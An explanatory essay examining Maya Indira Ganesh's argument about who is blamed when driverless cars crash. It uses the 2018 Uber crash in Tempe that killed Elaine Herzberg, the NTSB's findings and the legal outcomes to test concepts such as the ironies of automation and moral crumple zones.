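# Maya Indira Ganesh on responsibility for driverless car crashes

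## What happened in Tempe, and who was held responsible?

Maya Indira Ganesh studies technology and culture at the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where she is an associate director and senior research fellow, according to the university's page *Maya Indira Ganesh*. She took her doctorate at Leuphana University in Germany, according to CSaP's page *Dr Maya Indira Ganesh*. It dealt with the "ethics of autonomous driving" and grew into her 2025 book *Auto-Correct: The Fantasies and Failures of AI, Ethics, and the Driverless Car*. A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 is central to her argument that the people who work in and around driverless cars take the blame for failures they could hardly prevent.

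The crash killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue on the night of 18 March. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. The car was a Volvo XC90 owned by the ride-hailing company Uber, which had fitted it with its own automated driving system, the sensors and software that steer, brake and accelerate without a human driver. Rafaela Vasquez, 44, sat behind the wheel as the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and the system and take over if the system failed.

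*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives the fullest account of the crash. The NTSB, the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, looks for causes and does not assign fault or liability. US law keeps its accident reports out of evidence in civil suits for damages, and its findings of "probable cause" have no legal force against anyone.

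### The last six seconds

The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes when it came round a gentle curve beneath a freeway overpass at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit. Herzberg was already in the road, some 350 feet ahead. There was no crosswalk at that point. The nearest was 380 feet further north, and signs in the median told pedestrians to use it. From the car's own data the NTSB reconstructed this sequence:

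| Seconds before impact | Label the system gave Herzberg | Forecast and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
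| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer round |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; emergency recognised, braking held back |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | First alert to the safety driver; gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | | Vasquez takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time and tracked her until the crash, but the software wrongly predicted where she would go. It labelled each object and based its forecast on the usual goal of that kind of object and on the record of its positions. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded that record. It could assign a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane, but it assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as standing still. Neither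 forecast allowed for somebody walking steadily sideways into the car's path. A consistent label of "pedestrian" might have produced the right forecast, but the system never applied that label. Uber's design made no allowance for jaywalkers, although its trainees practised on a closed track with motorised dummies, partly to learn to look out for them.

A second design choice took effect once the system had recognised the emergency. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and the safety driver had a chance to act. It gave her no signal that this second had begun. After that, it would brake hard only if braking within set limits could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of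 the impact. The alert reached Vasquez a fifth of a second before impact, too late for any driver to act on it.

Besides imposing the one-second delay, Uber limited how hard the car could brake. It capped deceleration at 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. The brakes therefore needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum, but the car had only 1.2 seconds left. Uber later removed the delay and quadrupled the limit on how quickly deceleration could increase.

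The Volvo also had factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system took control. The two companies said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between competing commands. In simulations that Volvo ran after the crash, the factory braking avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her walk and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and the simulations assumed ideal sensors. But in a track test by Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom, the standard car also either missed the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it. Uber had tested on public roads without resolving the incompatibility between the two systems, but by December 2018 it had moved its radars to a different frequency and was leaving Volvo's braking on.

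### Where Vasquez was looking

A camera facing into the car recorded where Vasquez was looking. During the 31.5 minutes in which the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. In the nearly three minutes before the crash, she looked there 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds. Her last glance down began about six seconds before impact and ended about one second before it, almost exactly the period in which the system was relabelling Herzberg. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road.

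The camera did not show what lay at the bottom of the console. Vasquez told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet on which safety drivers logged events. The evidence is against her on both points. Earlier footage shows her putting a phone in the console before the drive, and the tablet showed no prompts and registered no touches around the time of the crash. Wired's *'I'm the Operator'* (2022), a feature by Lauren Smiley for which Vasquez gave interviews, reports that Hulu found her phone had been playing the talent show *The Voice* from 9:16 pm to 9:59 pm. The car hit Herzberg at 9:58. The 34 percent figure measures only where she was looking. In a statement attached to the report, Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, described it as time spent "looking at her cell phone", which is an inference, though a well-supported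 one.

An attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash. The NTSB estimated that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond, even allowing for the curve, where drivers tend not to scan beyond their own lane. Tempe police calculated that Vasquez could have stopped more than 42 feet short. Their chief had at first said the collision would have been difficult to avoid because Herzberg came out of the shadows, and the dashcam video the police released gives the same impression. But investigators who went to the site at night found that visibility was considerably better than the video suggests.

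Visual Expert, a website that analyses the collision, objects to the comparison itself. It argues that people who supervise a self-driving car perform much worse than people who drive an ordinary one, and that the NTSB laid out this research and then reached a conclusion that contradicted it. The objection has some merit. The NTSB wrote of monitoring automation for failures that "humans are very poor at this task", and it called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the decline in attention when someone monitors a machine that seldom fails. She had been round this route about 70 times. But putting on a television programme goes well beyond letting one's mind wander, and Uber's rules forbade phones at the wheel. Flavio Beltran, a fellow safety driver whom Uber fired for taking a photograph on his phone, told Wired that he did not consider her conduct comparable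 to his own lapse.

### What the NTSB blamed

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her phone distracted her. It found that Uber contributed through inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of safety drivers and a lack of adequate measures against complacency, all of which it traced to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired (tests found methamphetamine in her blood) and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing.

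Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department and no dedicated safety manager. Supervisors had video of every safety driver but rarely watched it, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's before the crash. Yet the company knew that drivers were using their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 doing so, fired nine and gave the other nine more training.

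Until the autumn of 2017 Uber had put two people in each car, one behind the wheel and one beside them with a laptop to record events. It then replaced the second person with a tablet. The NTSB found that this removed a safeguard and gave the remaining driver more to do, including a task that took their eyes off the road. Uber told the agency that the change let it put more cars on the road. Some employees told Wired they had heard that the aim was to spread labour costs over more miles, though Uber says cost played no part. Five days before the crash Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers urging them to restore the second person.

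Arizona had required almost nothing of Uber. Governor Doug Ducey's 2015 executive order allowed testing without an application, and Uber submitted none. California required a permit. In December 2016 it revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company refused to get one, and the next day Uber loaded the cars onto trucks bound for Arizona. When the NTSB reported in late 2019, other developers could still test in Arizona on the same terms as Uber had.

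The order of these causes is open to argument. When the car reached Mill Avenue, Vasquez was almost the only safeguard left, because Uber had removed the second person, disabled the factory braking, and restricted what its own system could do in an emergency. Her inattention was the most immediate cause of the crash, but it was also foreseeable. Landsberg's statement criticizes her but also calls the crash "predictable and avoidable".

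### Settlements and charges

Compensation and punishment were matters for the courts, and the law treats them separately. Civil liability is a duty to compensate those harmed. The injured person or their family brings the claim, and the parties can settle it privately. Criminal liability means the state can punish someone for an offence. A prosecutor decides whether to bring charges and must prove them beyond reasonable doubt. One crash can lead to both kinds of liability, and a settlement does not rule out a prosecution.

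Uber reached a civil settlement with Herzberg's husband and daughter ten days after her death, but their lawyer would not reveal the terms, as Vanian (2018) reported in *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*. The daughter, Christine Wood, later told Wired that the sum was in the low millions. Months after the first settlement, Uber also settled with Herzberg's parents and son.

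The husband and daughter also took legal action against the public authorities. Associated Press' *Relatives of woman killed in Uber crash file $10M claim* (2019) describes a claim against Tempe over a brick path across the median. The family said the path was dangerous because it led to a place where nobody was supposed to cross. On the first anniversary of the death, they sued both the city and the state for wrongful death, according to KTAR, a Phoenix broadcaster. The city removed the path. It is unclear how the suit ended.

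The criminal case took more than five years. Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had a potential conflict of interest, so the Yavapai County Attorney's Office considered whether to charge Uber. In March 2019 it wrote a letter saying there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", as quoted in KQED's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. Meyer (2019) reported the decision as a clearance in *Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian's Self-Driving Car Death*. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who specialises in automated driving, read it more narrowly, telling KQED that the letter "doesn't exonerate Uber". It concerned only the corporation, and prosecutors could still pursue individual managers or employees. Vasquez was the only employee they pursued. A month after the letter, Uber's self-driving division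 received a $1 billion investment that valued it at $7.25 billion.

In 2020 prosecutors in Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, a felony with a minimum sentence of one year in prison. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). Under the plea agreement, the conviction becomes a misdemeanour if she completes the probation, according to KTNV's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. Because she pleaded guilty, there was no trial in which a jury would have weighed her conduct against her employer's.

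## Why does Ganesh think the person in the driver's seat gets the blame?

Ganesh was writing about responsibility for driverless car crashes before Herzberg died. In *Entanglement* (2017), she started from a May 2016 crash in Florida in which a Tesla Model S drove into the side of a large truck, killing the Tesla's driver. He had switched on Autopilot, a system that steers and controls the speed but relies on the driver to keep watch, and its software had mistaken the truck's white side for the sky. Ganesh calls him a test driver, but he was a customer using a feature that Tesla had released to the public in a trial version. In its statement of condolence, Tesla stressed that drivers must accept a notice about keeping "control and responsibility for your vehicle" before they can turn Autopilot on. Ganesh pointed out that the name suggests the opposite, because anyone who has flown knows an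 autopilot as the thing that flies the plane.

To work out who should answer for such a crash, Ganesh distinguished responsibility from accountability, though people often use the words interchangeably. Responsibility implies intention, so only a human being can have it, while accountability covers many actors and the interactions between them. In Florida these would include the driver who misunderstood what Autopilot meant, the software that misread the truck and the company that failed to foresee either mistake. Ganesh asked how to hold all of them accountable, and to what extent, but left the answer to later work. Her distinction also implies, though she did not say so, that a faulty design does not by itself clear the driver, since one person can be responsible for a crash for which many others are accountable.

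Ganesh drew on aviation and spaceflight for evidence that complex crashes rarely have one culprit. The historian Peter Galison found that accounts of air accidents showed equally strong tendencies to blame a person and to blame the technology. The causes seemed both to come down to a few critical actions and to extend into the habits of whole organisations. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found similarly widespread causes behind the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded 73 seconds into its ascent when seals on its boosters failed in the cold. People at NASA had known about the weakness for over a year. Without corruption or ill intent, they had slowly loosened what they considered an acceptable risk, which Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. Madeleine Clare Elish and Tim Hwang studied the history of the aircraft autopilot and found that pilots were still held responsible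 for accidents even as cockpits became more automated, a habit they summed up as "praise the machine" and "punish the human".

These findings fit together less neatly than Ganesh implies. Galison describes two competing tendencies, while Elish and Hwang describe a bias in one direction, and only the bias would explain why operators in particular get the blame. The history also gives no reason to blame the company alone. If a complex crash seldom has one culprit, neither Uber nor Vasquez was the only culprit at Tempe.

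### The irony of automation

Tempe became a main case in Ganesh's doctoral thesis, *The ethical apparatus* (2021), where she makes her argument in the chapter "The Ironies of Autonomy". She had published an earlier version as an article in 2020. She begins with the deaths of Herzberg and of three Tesla drivers in Florida, California and the Chinese province of Hebei. She argues that all four crashes involved a faulty handover of control between the car and a person, because each driver was distracted or took over too slowly. The evidence for this is weak in Hebei, where the driver's father said that Autopilot was on and Tesla said the wreck was too badly damaged to tell. In the three Tesla crashes the person in the driver's seat died, so only in Tempe could the law punish an operator for somebody else's death.

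Ganesh's explanation builds on *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, mainly about the control of industrial plants. Bainbridge observed that designers who regard the operator as unreliable try to automate the job, then leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate. The operator is usually left with two tasks, watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong. The irony of automation is that the operator has to check that the machine is working properly, even though the machine is there because it does the job better than the operator.

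Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching something on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. She also argued that skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has only been monitoring may be clumsy on taking over, just when a fault calls for unusual skill. That operator also lacks a feel for the current state of the process. People who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get it. And a computer may make decisions faster, and using more factors, than anyone can check, so Bainbridge wrote that the monitor "has been given an impossible task". For failures that unfold within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

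Some of Bainbridge's points fit Uber's test car closely. She noted that a classic way to keep operators attentive is to make them keep a log, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Uber's safety drivers kept a log on a tablet. Her rule for fast failures also applies, since Uber had restricted its software's ability to brake in the last seconds. Her other points fit badly. Braking for a pedestrian takes no rare skill, and nothing suggests that Vasquez had lost it. The half-hour limit doesn't explain much either, because the car had been driving itself for only 19 minutes and Vasquez's long looks down had begun on the previous lap.

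Bainbridge wrote about the design of the operator's job, and Ganesh adds the question of blame. Her irony of autonomy is that a car called autonomous relies on many people, who must then answer for its errors. She also thinks machine learning has made the supervisor's position worse. The car's software makes statistical estimates of what is ahead, and when an estimate is wrong, the supervisor can't see into or correct the system that made it. Ganesh writes that it is then "near-impossible to intervene".

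Ganesh is half right about the Tempe crash. Vasquez could not have known that the software kept reclassifying Herzberg, but she didn't need to know that to watch the road and brake. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had time to do both. However, even an attentive supervisor could not have known whether the car was about to brake by itself. After about 70 trips round the route, it would have been natural to wait and see. At 44 mph the car travels about 65 feet each second, and Tempe police thought Vasquez had only about 42 feet to spare, so a short wait could have turned a safe stop into a slower collision.

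### A test drive near Philadelphia

Ganesh saw the contradictions of the supervisor's job on a test drive in March 2018, the month of the Tempe crash. She rode in a Tesla near Philadelphia with a friend, a doctor who hoped Autopilot would free up time on her long commutes. The friend said the ride was so smooth that it was easy to forget she was driving. Tesla's representative told her to keep her hands on the wheel at all times but not to fight it, and to "just let the wheel guide you".

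She could not manage both. Autopilot would not engage when she gripped the wheel firmly, because the system treated a firm grip as a sign that she wanted to drive. It came on when she held the wheel lightly, but she tightened her grip whenever the car's behaviour confused her, which switched it off again. At one point the car overtook another faster and closer than she would have liked. The beeps that mark each change of control sounded constantly, while the representative kept advising her to "let Auto-pilot do its job". She complained that it was like learning to drive all over again. She went on to buy a Tesla, according to Ganesh's acknowledgements.

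Ganesh concludes that the person in the seat has to be relaxed and vigilant at once, ready to take over at any moment. The friend's first outing as a customer illustrates that demand, but it isn't evidence of how trained people cope with it. The friend's difficulty was not yet knowing what the car would do, whereas Vasquez knew the route and the car well, and the NTSB attributed her distraction to complacency.

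### From the loop to the crumple zone

Engineers and lawyers use the term "human in the loop" for a person who supervises an automated process and can step in. The idea came to driverless cars from aviation, and Ganesh objects that it treats supervisors as in control no matter how little they can do. She draws on the legal scholar Meg Leta Jones, who argues that US law on automation treats people and machines as separate things joined by a loop, although every automated system is a mixture of both. Jones thinks rules based on that assumption protect people less than they are supposed to.

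In aviation, a federal regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft. Elish found in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that courts have consistently upheld this rule while autopilots have taken over more of the flying. Under the certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take control (Uber's car gave Vasquez a fifth of a second). If a pilot who gets that much time still fails to cope, the autopilot has not malfunctioned, so the pilot is the only part of the system left to blame.

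Elish, an anthropologist, calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest operator takes the blame, which protects the technology. In her definition, people misattribute responsibility to someone who had "limited control" over an automated system. One of her two main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because the control room's information about the water level was misleading, and newspapers blamed human error.

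The other is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice blocked its airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the junior pilots pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. A typical report didn't mention until its second half that Airbus had recognised the icing problem and was beginning to replace the sensors.

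The human operator is not always blamed. In the mid-1980s a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technician could not have known about the fault unless patients reported pain, and that months of inquiry had traced it to the manufacturer before the story became public. She expects moral crumple zones to form right after a highly publicised accident. This fits the Tempe crash, where within days the city's police chief told a reporter that Uber would likely not be at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver.

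Calling Vasquez a moral crumple zone, as Elish defines the term, means claiming that she had little control and that people blamed her wrongly. Both claims need evidence. Ganesh's paraphrase, that humans are "ultimately responsible" when more advanced software fails, omits these conditions and makes the pattern sound universal, which the Therac-25 contradicts. The Tempe crash most resembles Flight 447, because the pilots and Vasquez could have had the information they needed, but the system's design left them badly placed to use it. The operators at Three Mile Island had the wrong information. Elish deals with how the public sees blame and sets legal liability aside, so her theory does not predict what a court will decide.

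### The camera facing the driver

Much of the evidence against Vasquez came from a camera pointed at her. Ganesh discusses such cameras in *The endless human–machine monitoring loop of human bodies, minds and hearts*, an essay published by the Rockefeller Foundation. She writes that the loop has become a spiral, in which a machine watches the driver while the driver watches the car. She expects monitoring to extend to affective computing, which tries to infer people's emotions from their faces, posture and gait. She found 47 patents of this kind for vehicles, including a patent application for determining a driver's psychological state from the force on the brake and the steering wheel. She adds that patents may signal intent rather than a working technology, and cites a review of a thousand studies that found readings of emotion from faces alone "at best incomplete".

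Ganesh says monitoring disciplines drivers into staying alert and protects companies from liability if a driver turns out to have been distracted. Uber's camera did little to keep drivers alert, because supervisors rarely watched the footage. It did more to protect Uber from liability, but the footage that showed investigators the driver's glances away from the road also helped to show that nobody had been checking on her, and the NTSB faulted the company for that.

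### A verdict that no court had reached

In both the 2020 article and the thesis, Ganesh writes that Vasquez "was found guilty" of negligent homicide. Prosecutors had only charged her, as the headline of the Guardian story that Ganesh cites shows. Nieman Storyboard's *Reconstructing a murky maze of blame*, an article about Wired's 2022 feature, still describes her as charged. Vasquez eventually pleaded guilty to a lesser offence and was never convicted of homicide.

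The mistake matters because Ganesh rests her conclusion on it. She writes that neither the companies nor the state was liable in the end, and that only Vasquez landed in the moral crumple zone. But the criminal case had barely begun when she wrote this. She could point to the decision to charge one employee and not the company, which fits her theory but is evidence only of how prosecutors saw the matter. A conviction at trial would have been better evidence than either that decision or Vasquez's later plea, because a jury would have heard the case against Uber's design and blamed Vasquez anyway.

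Her statement about the companies also needs correcting. Uber avoided criminal charges, but it had settled with Herzberg's family. Visual Expert makes the same mistake in stating that Uber "escaped all liability". A settlement is not a finding of liability, but it costs money, so it is more accurate to say that the company paid while the employee faced prison.

### Was there a handover to fail?

Ganesh's explanation that the handover was faulty also does not fit the Tempe crash well. In a handover from machine to person, the car detects a problem and alerts the person to take over. Uber's car withheld its alert until Vasquez had already looked up, when it was too late for anyone to help. Her failure was in monitoring, because she was supposed to notice the danger without a prompt.

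Uber had built a car that waited too long to alert Vasquez, its last safeguard, which strengthens the complaint against the company. But the delay also makes her inattention more serious, because without a timely warning, preventing a crash depended on her watching the road.

Ganesh still includes the handover in her account in *Auto-Correct*, which deals with crashes in its second chapter. In a 2025 interview, *Irony is an opportunity for ambivalence*, Dmitry Muravyov, a doctoral researcher at TU Delft, summarized that chapter to her by listing three patterns: people who cannot take over when they need to, computer vision that fails to register objects properly, and roads that do not suit the car. "This is exactly it," she replied. Neither mentioned Vasquez or her plea.

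Ganesh gave an older example of blaming people for a new machine. She told Muravyov that when cars first appeared on American streets, jaywalking laws shifted responsibility for collisions onto pedestrians. The example applies to the Tempe crash, where the NTSB counted Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk among the contributing factors, so the official account faulted her as well as Vasquez.

### How far Vasquez was to blame

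The case against Vasquez doesn't depend on a theory of automation. Uber employed her to watch the road and prevent crashes like this one, and there is strong evidence that her phone was playing a television show. The show had been on for about 40 minutes when the car hit Herzberg, so she had plenty of time to turn it off. In the Rockefeller Foundation essay, Ganesh accepts that Vasquez did not stay alert and ready to take over. Elish considers it reasonable to hold people accountable, because machines cannot answer to society in the same way.

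Bainbridge supplies the best reply. If people cannot keep watching an uneventful scene, a company that relies on their watching as its last safeguard should expect that safeguard to fail. The NTSB made the same point about human attention, and Uber had particular reason to know it because it had already caught other drivers using their phones. Vasquez might have been daydreaming when Herzberg stepped into the road even if her phone had been switched off.

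This reply is better at showing that Uber was at fault than that Vasquez was not. Bainbridge was describing people who try to pay attention and can't keep it up, and the evidence suggests Vasquez was not trying. It was still her choice to watch something, though boredom helps explain why she wanted to and may reduce the blame she deserves, since Uber had made the lapse likely and done little to prevent it.

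Ganesh's argument is stronger when she asks why the blame stopped with Vasquez. The letter's conclusion that there was no basis for charging Uber came months before the NTSB published its findings on the company's safety culture. Prosecutors charged Vasquez in 2020, after those findings were public, but did not charge any manager.

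## How does the word "autonomy" shift responsibility, in Ganesh's account?

Ganesh connects the blame that fell on Vasquez with how people talk about driverless cars. In her thesis, she argues that standards bodies, regulators, companies and journalists create the impression of autonomy through the names they give the car and the things they choose to measure, and that autonomy is not a component engineers fit to a car. She borrows the philosopher Michel Foucault's term "apparatus" for this mixture of institutions, rules and expert statements, and also uses it in its ordinary sense of a measuring device. She points out that a device whose scale ends at 100 cannot show a value of 101.

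### Measuring the car by the person's absence

The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) publishes the best-known measure, a scale from 0 to 5. A person does all the driving at Level 0, and an automated system does all of it at Level 5, in any conditions that a human driver could manage. The graphic for the 2014 version showed a solid grey figure at a solid blue steering wheel at Level 0. Both lost their shading at higher levels, until only a dotted outline remained. The 2018 version dropped the figure and described the levels in words. Ganesh objects that the scale makes full autonomy look like the natural end point and leaves out how much automation ordinary cars already have, such as lane assistance.

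The scale can also serve the opposite purpose, because drivers can use a level to see how much of the job is still theirs. But the image of a fading driver is misleading for a test car. Uber was trying to build a car that could drive itself, and until it succeeded, it needed Vasquez's full attention.

California requires companies that test cars there to report each year how often the cars "disengage", meaning that the technology failed or the test driver had to take control. People treat the miles between disengagements as another measure of how autonomous a car is, although a company can improve its figure by testing on empty highways. Ganesh calls every disengagement "a mini-crash", an idea she credits to her colleague Nishant Shah. But it is also a moment when a safety driver did the job properly, and a cautious driver who takes over early makes the car look worse.

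Both measures treat autonomy as something that passes from the person to the car. But Sven Beiker, an automotive engineer in California, told Ganesh that she should ask where the driverless car would arrive rather than when. He expected it first on fixed routes in tightly controlled places, such as airports. If he is right, a car's autonomy depends on its surroundings, and Ganesh infers that a crash could reflect a policy that failed to enforce safety standards for testing. An account of the Tempe crash would then include Arizona's role, as the NTSB's did.

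### The 94 percent

People who promote driverless cars often start from the claim that human error causes 94 percent of crashes. Ganesh quotes this claim from the website of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator. In *Futuramas of the present*, Braun and Randell (2020) traced the figure and a slightly older version, 93 percent, to two American studies.

In the earlier study, carried out in the 1970s, researchers at Indiana University concluded that human error was a cause of at least 64 percent of the crashes they investigated and a probable cause of about 93 percent, which is the figure people repeat. They also found that the environment was a probable cause of 34 percent and the vehicle of 13 percent. The three probable-cause figures add up to about 140 percent, so many of the crashes must have had more than one cause.

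The 94 percent comes from a national survey that the regulator reported to Congress in 2008. Its investigators gave each crash a single "critical reason", which they defined as the last event in the chain of causes. They assigned it to the driver in 94 percent of crashes, and to the vehicle and the environment in 2 percent each. Because the driver is usually the last person able to prevent a crash, this method was likely to produce a high figure for drivers. The figure doesn't show that replacing drivers with computers would prevent nine crashes in ten, an inference that Braun and Randell attack.

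The same method would explain the Tempe crash poorly. An investigator looking for the last event could choose Vasquez's glance at the console and so omit Uber's decision, months earlier, to remove the second person from the car. The NTSB avoided this omission by also listing contributing factors.

Braun and Randell also think that death and injury are built into car travel, and that nobody can divide them up between driver, vehicle and environment. If that were true, singling out Uber's design would be as hard as singling out Vasquez. Ganesh's argument needs only the narrower criticism, which shows how a way of counting can make the driver look like the whole problem. It does not show that driver error is rare or unimportant.

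### The people behind the software

Ganesh also objects that talk of autonomy hides a great deal of human work. She uses Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi's term "heteromation" for poorly paid or unpaid work that keeps an apparently automatic system running. Ekbia and Nardi distinguish it from automation, in which the machine has the main role, by saying that in heteromation "the machine calls for help".

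A driverless car needs this help because its sensors can detect an object without the software identifying it. The software learns to tell a pedestrian from a road divider from images in which people have labelled both. Ganesh describes companies that hire workers in low-income countries, including Kenya and India, to do the labelling, though nobody was testing driverless cars in public in those two countries. European carmakers use specialist firms that call themselves AI companies. Ordinary internet users do some of the work unpaid when they pick out storefronts in pictures to prove to a website that they are human. When labels are wrong or missing, somebody has to correct or add them.

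A transport researcher at an American university told Ganesh that, with fast 5G connections, "we can just patch in crowd workers from Pakistan or wherever" to interpret any image a car could not. She notes that he assumed a flawless connection between Pakistan and a car anywhere in the world. He was describing something he thought possible, so the remark is better evidence of how he regarded the workers than of how any company runs its cars. In Tempe, such a worker would have had less than six seconds to identify Herzberg, and would have been another supervisor, further from the road than Vasquez and with even less control.

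Ganesh doesn't establish that bad labelling contributed to Herzberg's death. She concedes that it is hard to grasp whether or how labelling an image affects a crash. The NTSB's findings point instead to how Uber had designed the software's forecasts and braking.

Ganesh calls the labellers "low-wage", but her complaint about the safety driver's job is that its demands put the operator in the "hot seat". After the crash, the labellers stayed out of sight, while Vasquez, the safety driver, became the most visible person in the case. Heteromation can explain why people overlook workers when a car performs well, but we need the concept of the moral crumple zone to explain why one of those workers is blamed when it fails.

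### Human machines and human culprits

In the 2025 interview, Ganesh told Muravyov that the technology industry deals with the failures of driverless cars partly by making the machine seem human and partly by blaming humans. Her main example of making the machine seem human is Waymo, the driverless car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In *What Is an Autonomous Vehicle?* (2025), the first chapter of *Auto-Correct*, she discusses tweets from December 2020 in which John Krafcik, Waymo's chief executive, described a human driver as a combination of hardware and software. He presented Waymo's product, the Waymo Driver, as a replacement for a licensed driver.

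Ganesh thinks people are more forgiving of a machine that feels human, though she offered Muravyov no evidence for this. She also told him that Andrew Ng, formerly chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, had asked people to be considerate because the technology was still learning. The part about learning seems to be her paraphrase. In the words she quotes in her thesis, Ng said that pedestrians should be "lawful and considerate" and that people have always changed their behaviour to suit new technology. His quoted words are a better example of putting the burden on humans than of making a machine seem human.

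Calling software a driver could also work against the company that sells it. Drivers are responsible for their driving, so if a company says its product replaces a licensed driver, it is natural to ask why the company should not take on that responsibility, as some laws now require.

Ganesh's precedent for blaming humans is jaywalking, which became an offence in the United States in the 1920s under pressure from the car industry. Drawing on the historian Peter Norton, she explains that people had always walked freely in the street and were used to horse-drawn carriages, so they could not judge how fast a car was coming.

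The jaywalking precedent fits Herzberg better than Vasquez. Uber designed software that made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so a rule about where pedestrians should walk had become an assumption about where they would be. The jaywalking story is convincing because an industry campaigned for a new offence and got it, whereas prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, an existing offence that isn't specific to automation.

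### Imagined crashes and real ones

Ganesh also thinks public debate about the ethics of driverless cars focused on the wrong crashes. Much of it began with the Trolley Problem, a thought experiment by the philosopher Philippa Foot. In it, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and the driver can save them by turning onto another track, where the trolley will kill one. Writers on driverless cars asked how a car should choose in a similar emergency.

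The MIT Media Lab put that question to the public in an online game called the Moral Machine. Players saw a driverless car with failed brakes and decided whom it should spare. They gave 39.6 million answers, mostly preferring to save humans over animals, the young over the old and more lives over fewer. The researchers hoped these preferences would inform the companies that design "moral algorithms" and the officials who regulate them. Both exercises contributed to machine ethics, the project of building moral decision-making into machines.

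Ganesh writes that when real crashes happened, this kind of ethics gave way to the conventional approach, in which the human operator is liable. The evidence for that generalisation is thin, since Vasquez was the only surviving operator in the four crashes Ganesh discusses. But her contrast between imagined and real crashes is a good one. The car in the Moral Machine can tell a doctor from a thief, whereas Uber's car could not determine whether Herzberg was a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Uber's car also faced no dilemma, since braking would not have meant sacrificing anyone.

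Uber's engineers had still made a moral choice before the crash when they accepted a slower response to real emergencies in return for fewer false alarms. Ganesh quotes a defence of trolley cases by Jean-François Bonnefon and others who worked on the Moral Machine. They admit that the cases are unrealistic but say they stand for a real dilemma that "emerges at a statistical level", when engineers decide how to distribute risk over many journeys. Uber's decision to delay braking was of that kind. Ganesh worries that such calculations will replace moral reasoning, but in Tempe it would have helped if somebody had examined this one more carefully.

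Ganesh writes that the industry was "perhaps" showing concern for ethics as a way to evade regulation, but she does not say that companies promoted the Trolley Problem to escape blame. Much of her evidence points to academics and the press as its promoters. The philosopher Patrick Lin, who has close ties to the car industry, told her that he had done a good deal to spread the thought experiment, and he defended it as a useful challenge for designers. In *What Is an Autonomous Vehicle?* she observes that Waymo never talks explicitly about the ethics of autonomous driving.

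### Did the talk move the liability?

Ganesh shows that people described cars as autonomous and that prosecutors charged the person sitting in one. To show that the description helped cause the charge, she would need evidence that it influenced someone who decided the case.

The prosecutors' known statements don't show that ideas about autonomy influenced their decisions. The parts of the 2019 letter about Uber that reporters quoted state that there was "no basis" for criminal liability, but give no reason. The evidence against Vasquez was the kind a prosecutor might use against any distracted driver: what her phone was playing, where she was looking and how soon she could have stopped. A prosecutor could bring that case without having any view about autonomy.

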